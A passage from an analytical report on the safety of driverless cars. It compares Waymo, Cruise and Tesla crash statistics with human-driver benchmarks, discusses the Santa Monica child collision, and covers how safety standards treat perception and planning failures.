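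They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, but with only 13 crashes, the uncertainty range runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often. The estimate from Waymo's own table, of no real difference, is just inside that range. It is based on more crashes, but only those with injuries, and depends on the assumption about how those crashes split.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every company that files federal reports. In rear-end crashes serious enough to cause an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars struck another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers in such crashes strike other vehicles as often as they are struck. Without Waymo, the figure for driverless cars was 14 per 100, but so few crashes remained that it could be anywhere from 0 to 45.

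This ratio can fall because a car keeps its distance and strikes fewer vehicles, or because it brakes for shadows and gets struck more often. If needless braking doubled the number of times a car was struck, its ratio would halve without any improvement in how it follows traffic.

The study by Teoh and colleagues gives a rough measure of how often an automated car is to blame when another vehicle hits it from behind. Their full sample, which includes supervised cars, had 53 rear-end crashes that someone might have reported to police. The automated car was the striking vehicle in about 6 percent of them (three crashes), but they judged it the likely or possible main contributor in 13 percent (seven crashes). So they thought it was probably or possibly to blame in at least four of the 50 or so crashes in which it was hit from behind.

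Four in 50 may be too low because the companies write the descriptions. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, code the descriptions, then compared the results with separately recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model coded only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies frame events. The descriptions also left out the airbag in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which one deployed, so they could leave out hard braking too.

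### Standing still when hit

The automated car was stopped beforehand in 58 percent of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, but in 38 percent of the more serious ones, those that someone might have reported to police. Very light contacts therefore account for much of the impression that robotaxis are usually hit while stopped. In 41 percent of the crashes that Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

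A car may stop because the light is red, so a stop is not necessarily a failure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers Waymo's early testing, lists 14 real rear-end collisions and two simulated ones. In 15 of the 16, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo car had stopped or was slowing gradually for a signal or for traffic.

Jang compared driverless cars with human-driven ones in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 percent. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was stationary less often than the human-driven one, at 52 percent compared with 65 percent.

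Needless braking would lower the share of rear-ended driverless cars that were stationary, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving. The figures do show a lower share, but other things, such as fewer waits at traffic lights, would also lower it, and the figures alone are not enough to identify the cause. Jang's conclusion that the data show no sign of abrupt braking getting driverless cars hit therefore does not follow.

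The sideswipes have a more ordinary explanation, which is that robotaxis stop at the kerb to pick up passengers. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation, categorises 1,437 crashes of automated cars from July 2021 to June 2025. In 94 percent of same-direction sideswipes, the other vehicle hit the automated car. Of the cars hit without a safety driver, 43 percent were stopped, 24 percent were picking up a passenger and 10 percent were parked. In one case, a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV. Of the cars hit with a safety driver, only 24 percent were stopped, and none were parked or picking anyone up. Much of the difference comes from robotaxis' work at the kerb, which has little to do with perception.

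The same presentation gives a rough idea of how often missed obstacles lead to contact. In 144 of the crashes, or 10 percent, the car ran forward into something other than moving traffic. Most of these crashes were with objects such as debris or a chain across part of a parking lot, 21 were with pedestrians or animals, and 12 were with parked vehicles. Rear-end crashes were three times as common. Some of the 144 were scrapes on speed bumps, and in others the software may have detected the object but the car hit it anyway.

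### What the old takeover reports showed

Before driverless services existed, takeovers were the main public evidence of failure. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues) analysed California's reports from September 2014 to November 2016. In 1.1 million miles of driving, 144 test cars had 5,328 takeovers and 42 accidents, or one accident for every 127 takeovers. The paper attributed 64 percent of the takeovers to machine learning, a category that includes both perception and decisions.

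One of their cases shows how hesitation can lead to a crash. A Waymo prototype slowed for a right turn, stopped, and then crept forward so that its sensors could see the cross traffic. The driver behind also stopped, thought the car was completing its turn when it moved, and drove into it. That driver was legally at fault, but the researchers assigned the prototype a significant share of the responsibility.

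A later analysis, which Khan and colleagues summarise, covers 2014 to 2018. It started with almost 160,000 takeovers but excluded about 147,000 because two companies had described theirs too uniformly. It attributed 35 percent of the 5,731 takeovers it finally used to planning, 26 percent to hardware and software, and 21 percent to perception.

These percentages don't show whether failures tend toward stopping or collision, because the researchers sorted takeovers by which part of the software failed, not by what the car was about to do. The "perception" category includes both missing a real cyclist and detecting one that isn't there. Takeovers probably also over-represent failures that send the car toward a collision, because a test driver has to step in when the car is about to hit something, while a needless slowdown is often over before anyone reacts.

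Companies also counted takeovers differently. Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left out those in which nothing bad would have followed. That would remove many harmless stops from its figures, while another company might report them all.

### Waymo and Cruise

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco. Supervised test cars crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than both, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

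The two companies' crashes also differed in type. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that someone might have reported to police, and compared them with Waymo's 64. Rear-end crashes made up 17 percent of Cruise's crashes and 30 percent of Waymo's. In 29 percent of Cruise's crashes, one vehicle drove into the side of the other at a right angle, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. They considered the automated car a likely or possible main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's crashes and 16 percent of Waymo's.

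With so few crashes, chance could explain much of this. Cruise's crashes also happened mostly in San Francisco in 2023, while Waymo's were spread over more cities and mostly came a year later. But both companies used learned perception with lidar, and one had a far worse record at intersections. If that difference is real, how these cars fail depends on each company's software as well as on the technology they share.

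### Networks, planners and settings

If failures tend toward stopping, the networks may be reporting false obstacles more often than they miss real ones, or the planners may be stopping on weak evidence. The setting could also explain it, because a driverless car on a city street can stop almost anywhere and has nobody on board to override it.

Nothing suggests that neural networks inherently tend to report false obstacles rather than miss real ones. In Kaul and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes, some detectors tended toward false obstacles and others toward misses. Crash statistics cannot show which error is more common in commercial cars, because the federal reports do not record what the software perceived.

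Investigating an individual failure can sometimes show whether perception or planning caused it, and the cause is often planning. Many of Waymo's cars stalled during the power cut because of a rule about asking for confirmation, and in most of its recalls over cars that kept driving when they should have stopped, the software had detected the hazard. Planning has therefore caused well-documented failures of both kinds. But these cases are a small and unusual sample, and the explanations come mostly from the companies.

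The statistical evidence that the setting matters is better. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) identifies a large group of driver-assistance crashes that are mainly rear-end collisions on highways. Many involve a Tesla, typically with damage to its front and to the rear of the other vehicle. Robotaxi crashes show the reverse pattern, even though both kinds of car rely on learned perception.

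Several differences could explain the reversal. Drivers can cancel a needless slowdown, so missed obstacles become the more visible failure. Highway speeds also leave less time to correct a late detection, and Teslas lack lidar. Reporting may exaggerate the contrast, since Tesla learns of most crashes from data its cars transmit, and a hard frontal impact is probably more likely to trigger a transmission than a light rear impact. The comparison shows that robotaxi results do not carry over to driver assistance, but because these differences occur together, it does not show which matters most.

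The largest gap in the evidence is on freeways. Waymo's table covers only surface streets, and Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo did not yet drive there without a human driver. In most of Waymo's known freeway failures, its cars drove into closed lanes, but there is no public count of how often they stopped needlessly on freeways.

The new rules may not close this gap. Since the ban in November 2026, Waymo can test on California's freeways only with a specialist in the car. The company has to report when the car brakes hard for no reason, but it may not have to report when the specialist steers the car away from a closed lane, unless a system failure prompted the takeover. The state's records would then show mostly needless braking, even if both happened equally often.

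## How does the failure profile change a comparison with human drivers?

People often crash because they are drunk, texting or asleep, and driverless cars avoid these causes. But the cars drive into lanes closed off by cones and get stuck by the dozen when traffic lights stop working, which people rarely do. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. That rate leaves out several of the ways the cars fail, and it predicts their future safety less reliably than the same rate would for people.

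### How human drivers fail

Waymo, citing federal data, lists speeding, impaired driving, distraction and unbelted passengers as the top causes of fatal collisions. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, adds drowsiness to the list in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Most of these drivers could have recognised the hazard if they had been sober, awake and looking at the road. A driver doing 60 km/h instead of 40 may see a pedestrian equally well, but needs 17 metres instead of 8 to stop under hard braking. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at 50 km/h travels 28 metres without watching the road. A robotaxi monitors the road continuously, but may not correctly interpret a row of cones.

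Human errors are also mostly independent of one another. Ice, fog and holiday weekends raise the risk for many people at once, and crash rates are higher late at night, but each driver still reacts separately. Human drivers don't share software, so a single update can't make every driver in a city misjudge the same sign on the same morning.

Crash risk also varies a lot from person to person. The average human crash rate includes drunk and aggressive drivers, so a careful, sober driver has a lower rate than the average.

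### Waymo's benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

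Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the crash rate for human drivers would make them look about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

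Waymo then corrects the human crash rate for underreporting and location. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Because busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, Waymo also weights the human rate in each small area by how much its own cars drive there.

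After these corrections, human drivers have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had 0.67, which is 82 percent fewer. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 percent less frequent, and that comparison doesn't use the correction.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

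Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. The unrounded reduction is 94.82 percent, so human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes (55 / 0.9482), and Waymo's cars had 3.

A count of three could easily have been one or six by luck. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have λ crashes on average over a given distance, the chance of exactly k crashes is

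λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The 95 percent interval contains every λ for which a count of three would not be surprising. It runs from 0.62, where the chance of three or more crashes is 2.5 percent, to 8.77, where the chance of three or fewer is 2.5 percent. Dividing both limits by 58 gives between 1 and 15 percent of the human rate, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent.

This interval assumes that the crashes were independent and that Waymo's benchmark of 58 crashes is exact. It doesn't assume that the crash rate was the same in every city or year, because independent Poisson counts add up to a Poisson count. An error in the benchmark would matter more, but even if the true benchmark were 29, half of Waymo's figure, three crashes would be 90 percent fewer, and the interval would start at 70 percent.

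Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes may be slightly low because Waymo relies on police reports to judge whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The human benchmark is probably too low as well, since Waymo does not correct it for unreported serious crashes.

At least two of the three serious-injury crashes probably had little to do with how the Waymo drove. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes the two fatal crashes involving a Waymo up to September 2025. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and a different car then hit and killed the motorcyclist. These two crashes are presumably among the three, because the serious-injury category includes deaths.

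Deaths are too rare to support a comparison on their own. The Argument calculates that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in 2.3 fatal crashes over the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by then, compared with Waymo's 2. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet". Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles, and the magazine reports that the company has walked back a claim that it is already reducing fatalities.

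### Independent studies

Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS compared police records with only the 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Over 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

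The two studies also allow a check on Waymo's benchmark. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, with the human rates from the IIHS study divided by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes in the same way as Waymo's benchmark.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS data | Reduction with each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 71% and 72% |
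| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.57 | 65% and 67% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.12 | 84% and 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.88 | 90% and 64% |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. The IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's location correction gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Matching locations more closely is fairer in principle, but it requires good estimates of how far people drive in each small area. San Francisco also accounts for about 33 of the 58 expected serious crashes, so Waymo's best-known figure depends heavily on this one benchmark, although the reduction is large with either benchmark.

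For police-reportable crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, the IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent for Waymo compared with human drivers. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this, and the IIHS data support that. Injury crashes made up 53 percent of human drivers' police-recorded crashes in San Francisco, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Police in San Francisco therefore probably record fewer minor crashes, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's reduction in the city was about 76 percent, though it had only five such crashes.

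Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence, and they come closer to measuring fault because a claim for damage or injury to someone else usually succeeds only if the insured driver was at least partly to blame. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent compared with people driving recent models, which have more safety technology, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

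The insurance research is not fully independent because Waymo took part in it. Insurance claims also miss harm that is hard to blame on the car. Insurers usually blame a driver who hits a robotaxi from behind, even if the robotaxi braked for a shadow.

### Empty cars and other objections

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of those with someone on board. In Jang's data from all companies, empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

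The IIHS figures allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars affect the comparison. Waymo's cars had 21 crashes with a known or possible injury, a 75 percent reduction compared with human drivers. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes and the reduction would have been 66 percent, so most of the difference would remain.

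Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also says that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

An empty seat is also a real safety benefit, as long as robotaxis don't add too much traffic. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel it out. Whether injuries rise depends on what the trips replace. At 18 percent of the human injury rate, a driverless car could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before injuries rose. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a bus or train ride probably adds risk, however well the car drives.

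In David Zipper's sceptical Bloomberg article, the expert Henry Liu said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the safety of automated vehicles. In The Argument's reply, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI said that Waymo publishes the data anyone would need, though analysis by outsiders would be more credible. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly answers Liu's objection. It covers only Waymo because no other company publishes the driverless mileage needed for the same calculation.

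According to Miller (2026), a report by Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal crashes. Miller considers the second finding wrong. Waymo had three serious crashes, or one per about 90 million miles. For the finding to hold, professional drivers in a dense city would need a lower rate than that, which seems unlikely, so differences in definitions or mileage may explain the result. The report also compares driving in different cities, even though crash rates vary greatly between them.

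### The child in Santa Monica

An average human driver is only one possible standard for comparison. After its car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo compared the car with a fully attentive driver instead.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 am, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went around its front and ran across the street from behind a large SUV. NHTSA had described the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB says it was waiting in the queue. The Waymo was travelling at 27 km/h (17 mph) and hit her while braking. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

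Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed to under 10 km/h (6 mph) before hitting her. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h (14 mph), with more than five times as much energy.

If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the two impacts differ because the modelled human starts braking about a quarter of a second later and so has 2 metres less in which to slow down. A computer could plausibly react that much faster than a person, so Waymo's claim is credible, but it only covers a human driver in the same place and at the same speed, as the model assumes.

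Koopman objects to this. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have avoided a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of a school drop-off beforehand or taking a different route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he makes the same objection to companies that call a crash physically unavoidable.

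Based on Waymo's own figures, the car would probably not have hit her if it had been travelling 2 mph slower, at 15 mph (24 km/h), the speed limit in the school zone that ended 12 metres before the crash site. Under constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²). With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started below √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching her.

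Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably over that limit moments earlier. At 27 km/h, it would have left the zone 1.6 seconds before reaching the crash site. But it had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. Even gentle acceleration could have taken it from 24 to 27 km/h in those 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone.

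Many real drivers would have done worse than either the car or the modelled human. The speed limit at the crash site was 40 km/h (25 mph). A person driving at that speed, with the reaction time implied by Waymo's model, would have hit the girl at or close to full speed.

The Waymo therefore probably did better than an attentive driver would have at the same speed, and much better than one driving at the speed limit, but worse than a driver who had slowed down for the school. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time and place. Its faster reaction doesn't settle this, and neither do crash statistics, because they compare the car with average drivers, including those who speed past schools.

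### Equal crash counts, unequal harm

Two fleets can have the same number of crashes but do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each has 100 crashes over the same distance. Fleet A tends to stop when its software is uncertain, so other drivers bump into its cars from behind. Fleet B tends to keep moving. The harm weights below are invented: 1 for a minor crash, 10 for a moderate injury, and 100 for a severe injury.

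| | Weight | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor crashes | 1 | 95 | 70 |
| Crashes with a moderate injury | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Crashes with a severe injury | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| All crashes | | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted harm | | 145 | 1,090 |

Fleet B does more than seven times as much harm, although both fleets have the same crash rate. This is a good reason to report serious injuries separately, as Waymo does.

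The ranking can still change if the comparison includes stops that cause no crash. Suppose fleet A also blocks traffic 10,000 times over the same distance, and each blockage counts as a tenth of a minor crash. Fleet A's total then rises by 1,000 to 1,145, slightly worse than fleet B's. If each blockage counts as only a hundredth, fleet A's total is 245, again much better than fleet B's. The comparison therefore depends on a judgement about how bad a blocked street is, which can't be derived from crash data.

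### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, which is why the company says they already cover the danger of cars that stop unexpectedly. But they leave out the late ambulance and the fire crews that Waymo cars held up during San Francisco's power cut.

The figures also exclude the freeway driving that led to California's ban in November 2026. They omit the cars that drove past stopped school buses, because those cars hit nobody. The human record has a similar gap, since a driver can be fined for passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Public data do not show whether people or robotaxis do this more often per stopped bus.

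Naomi Yarin and Preet Anand, who both used to work on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out that crash rates also omit rides that go badly wrong without a collision. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), they distinguish road safety, which concerns how the car moves, from "community safety", which concerns the people a ride affects, including passengers and those at the kerb.

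The Argument objects to critics who list strange robotaxi mistakes without saying how often they happen. It raises the question of how the number of dangerous things only a robotaxi would do compares with the number only a person would do. For injuries on city streets, Waymo's record clearly favours its robotaxis. For delayed ambulances and closed freeway lanes, nobody has published the rates needed to make the comparison.

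An average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers on some road network injure 100 people a year, two of whom are construction workers. A driverless fleet replaces those drivers and injures 48 people a year, eight of whom are construction workers. Total injuries fall by 52 percent, but the workers' risk is four times as high.

No such shift is visible in the groups that Waymo reports separately. Its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all more than 80 percent below the benchmark. The IIHS estimated a slightly higher cyclist crash rate than that of human drivers, but the estimate is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 percent lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer figures cover more than five times as many miles and are much stronger evidence. But there is no published benchmark for road workers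 or for children getting off school buses, the groups that some of Waymo's recalls concern.

### Why a good average says less about the future

The Poisson interval for serious crashes assumes that the crashes are independent. That assumption is reasonable for the three on record, at least two of which began with another driver's mistake. It may not hold for future crashes, because a flaw in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once.

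Suppose two fleets each average ten serious crashes a year in the long run. In the first fleet, the crashes are independent, so nearly every year brings between 4 and 17, and a few years of records give a good idea of the rate. The second fleet normally has none, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a faulty update or a natural disaster causes 100.

The second fleet has a 59 percent chance of going five years without a serious crash (0.9⁵). An analyst who then applied the Poisson method would put the fleet's rate below 0.74 serious crashes a year, when the true average is ten. Even with correct arithmetic, the estimate would be too low because the method wrongly assumes that this fleet's crashes are independent.

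More driving helps less with this problem than it seems to, because doubling the size of a fleet doubles the rate of evidence about ordinary crashes but does not make earthquakes or citywide power cuts more frequent. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its 271 million miles date from the following year and a half. Those miles probably include hundreds of millions of ordinary intersections but only 18 months of storms, blackouts and software releases. Its cars have also driven mostly in places with good weather, as Koopman told The New Republic, and Waymo says none of the cities in the comparison has appreciable snowfall.

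Self-driving software changes with each release, while the habits of human drivers in a city stay much the same from month to month. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, noting that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers do the same for other technology, such as emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. Combining the miles is a sensible way to measure the average effect so far. But a new release starts with no miles of its own and can introduce new failures. The version that Waymo began installing in August 2025 made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

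A good record over many releases is still evidence that a company catches most serious flaws before they reach the road. The IIHS study's 68 percent reduction is similar to the 64 percent that two of the same researchers found for Google's self-driving prototypes in 2017. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding, though they warn that the result may not apply to new locations or other companies. The past average is therefore useful for predicting ordinary crashes next year, but much less useful for estimating the chance that one error or disaster will cause many crashes on the same day.

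### Supervised cars and Tesla's statistics

If a human has to supervise a car, its crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of these mistakes. The car then crashes because of its software once every 10 million miles. Without the driver, it could crash every 10,000 miles.

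Better software can make the combination of car and driver less safe. If an update halves the number of mistakes but drivers come to trust the car and fail to correct four in 1,000, there will be a crash every 5 million miles, twice as often as before. The IIHS warns of this risk because supervising a car is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much.

Tesla has published crash statistics for its driver-assistance software since 2018. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported more than six million miles per crash with Autopilot in use, about nine times the distance it gave for the average American driver. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. It attributes a crash to Autopilot if the software was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver took over at the last moment.

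Critics have long objected that miles driven with Autopilot and miles driven without it are too different to compare, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose people have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, and Autopilot has no effect on either rate. If 90 percent of the miles with Autopilot are on highways, the crash rate with it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 per million miles. If only 20 percent of the miles without Autopilot are on highways, the crash rate without it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7. Autopilot would then appear to make driving about 2.6 times as safe, only because more of its miles were on highways.

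Using different definitions of a crash for the two drivers can distort the result even more. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. In Waymo's human benchmark, an airbag deployed in the driver's own car in 1.06 crashes per million miles. Comparing one driver's airbag crashes with another's police-reported crashes would make the first look almost four times as safe, even if they drove equally well.

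Tesla owners also drive newer cars than the average driver, and they can choose not to use the software in heavy rain or on a confusing road. When the software has trouble, they take over, so some of the hardest miles count as human driving. A fairer test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with and without the software.

Tesla has published less of the data needed for such a test than Waymo has. Lee told The Argument that Waymo is "clearly more transparent than Tesla". In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would help, especially if they were divided by type of road.

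Even a perfect comparison of this kind would show only whether a supervised Tesla is safer than a person driving without the system, not how safe the car would be without supervision. Crash rates leave out the mistakes that drivers correct. To estimate the car's safety without supervision, researchers would need Tesla to publish how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they had not.

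## What should a safety claim say about failures?

People who call a driverless fleet safe may have any of three standards in mind, and a fleet can meet one and fail the others. They may mean that it crashes less often than human drivers do on average, that it poses no unreasonable risk (no known hazard remains that the company could reasonably have reduced), or that its cars drive as a careful and competent human would.

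### Who uses which standard

| Claim | What it compares the fleet with | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes on average | All human drivers, including drunk and speeding ones | Companies' published statistics; one aim of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act |
| No unreasonable risk | Each hazard, and what the company could do about it | United Nations rules; Waymo's safety case; a bill in the US Congress |
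| Careful and competent driving | A good driver who is sober and paying attention | The UK Act; United Nations rules |

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The rules also require audited safety management, monitoring on the road and a data recorder in each car. They set no maximum crash rate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, describes the performance requirements as qualitative, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, lets each manufacturer explain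 how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and roads safer overall. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes ten such principles, including adapting to the weather and responding safely to emergency services. It decided against a numerical target because British fleets will be too small to provide enough data soon, and because crash figures arrive only after a car is authorised.

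Common-cause failures cast doubt on the department's expectation that a fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves like one. For example, an examiner who rides in one car learns little about what hundreds of them will do in a power cut.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driverless systems, and the UN rules do not change US law automatically. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would require manufacturers to have a safety case showing no unreasonable risk. According to The Trucker, they would have to hand it over only on request, and Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called the requirements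 "problematic" for that reason in Smart Cities Dive.

### Passing on average and failing on a known hazard

Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over some distance and a driverless fleet has 100, a reduction of 75 percent. Over the same distance, the fleet's cars enter closed lanes 50 times, and each entry has a 2 percent chance of injuring a worker. On average, this flaw causes one of the 100 crashes, so fixing it would raise the reduction only to 75.25 percent. But a careful driver would not enter a closed lane, and if the company knows about the flaw and could easily keep its cars away from closures, the risk to the workers is unreasonable.

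A fleet can also have a lower death rate than the average driver but a higher one than sober drivers. Koopman (2024) attributes 28 percent of US road deaths to alcohol or other impairment. If we assume that impaired drivers account for 1 percent of miles, everyone else has a death rate about 27 percent below the average. A fleet with a rate 20 percent below the average would then be about 10 percent more dangerous than unimpaired drivers. Koopman also notes that a 60-year-old driver is roughly 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, and that death rates per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between US states. A company can therefore make its cars look better or worse by choosing which drivers or states to compare them with.

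### Koopman's case against relying on averages

Koopman regards being safer on average than human drivers as one necessary measure among several. Koopman and Widen add that a fleet should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, and that it should follow industry safety standards, meet regulators' requirements for particular risks, and address ethical concerns. The negligence requirement matches how the law treats people. Someone who has driven for 30 years without a crash still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

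Koopman predicts in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that after each dramatic crash, people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. He is probably right, but this question is a biased way to measure safety because it covers the crashes that driverless cars have and leaves out the ones they avoid, which nobody sees.

The main reply to Koopman is that delaying deployment leads to more deaths. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized". Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The UK government likewise argues that demanding more than careful and competent driving would delay the benefits of self-driving cars.

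According to Koopman (2023), 36,096 people died on US roads in 2019. If driverless cars did a tenth of all driving and had 10 percent fewer deaths per mile, they would save roughly 360 lives a year, so a five-year delay would mean about 1,800 more deaths.

This argument is strong against waiting for perfect cars but much weaker as a defence of leaving a known hazard in place, because a company can often remove the hazard without withdrawing the fleet. Waymo suspended freeway driving more than once in 2026, but its cars could still carry passengers on city streets. The argument also assumes that the fleet prevents deaths, and showing this takes a great many miles of driving.

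### What a safety case does with a perception failure

ISO 21448, the standard for systems that work as designed but not well enough, sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the company knows about them. Engineers then try to make the known hazardous situations safer and to discover the unknown ones. For a pedestrian whom the detector misses in glare, the work might go like this:

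1. Engineers describe the hazard: the car keeps its speed towards a person in its lane.
2. They look for conditions that trigger it, such as a low sun straight ahead and a wet road.
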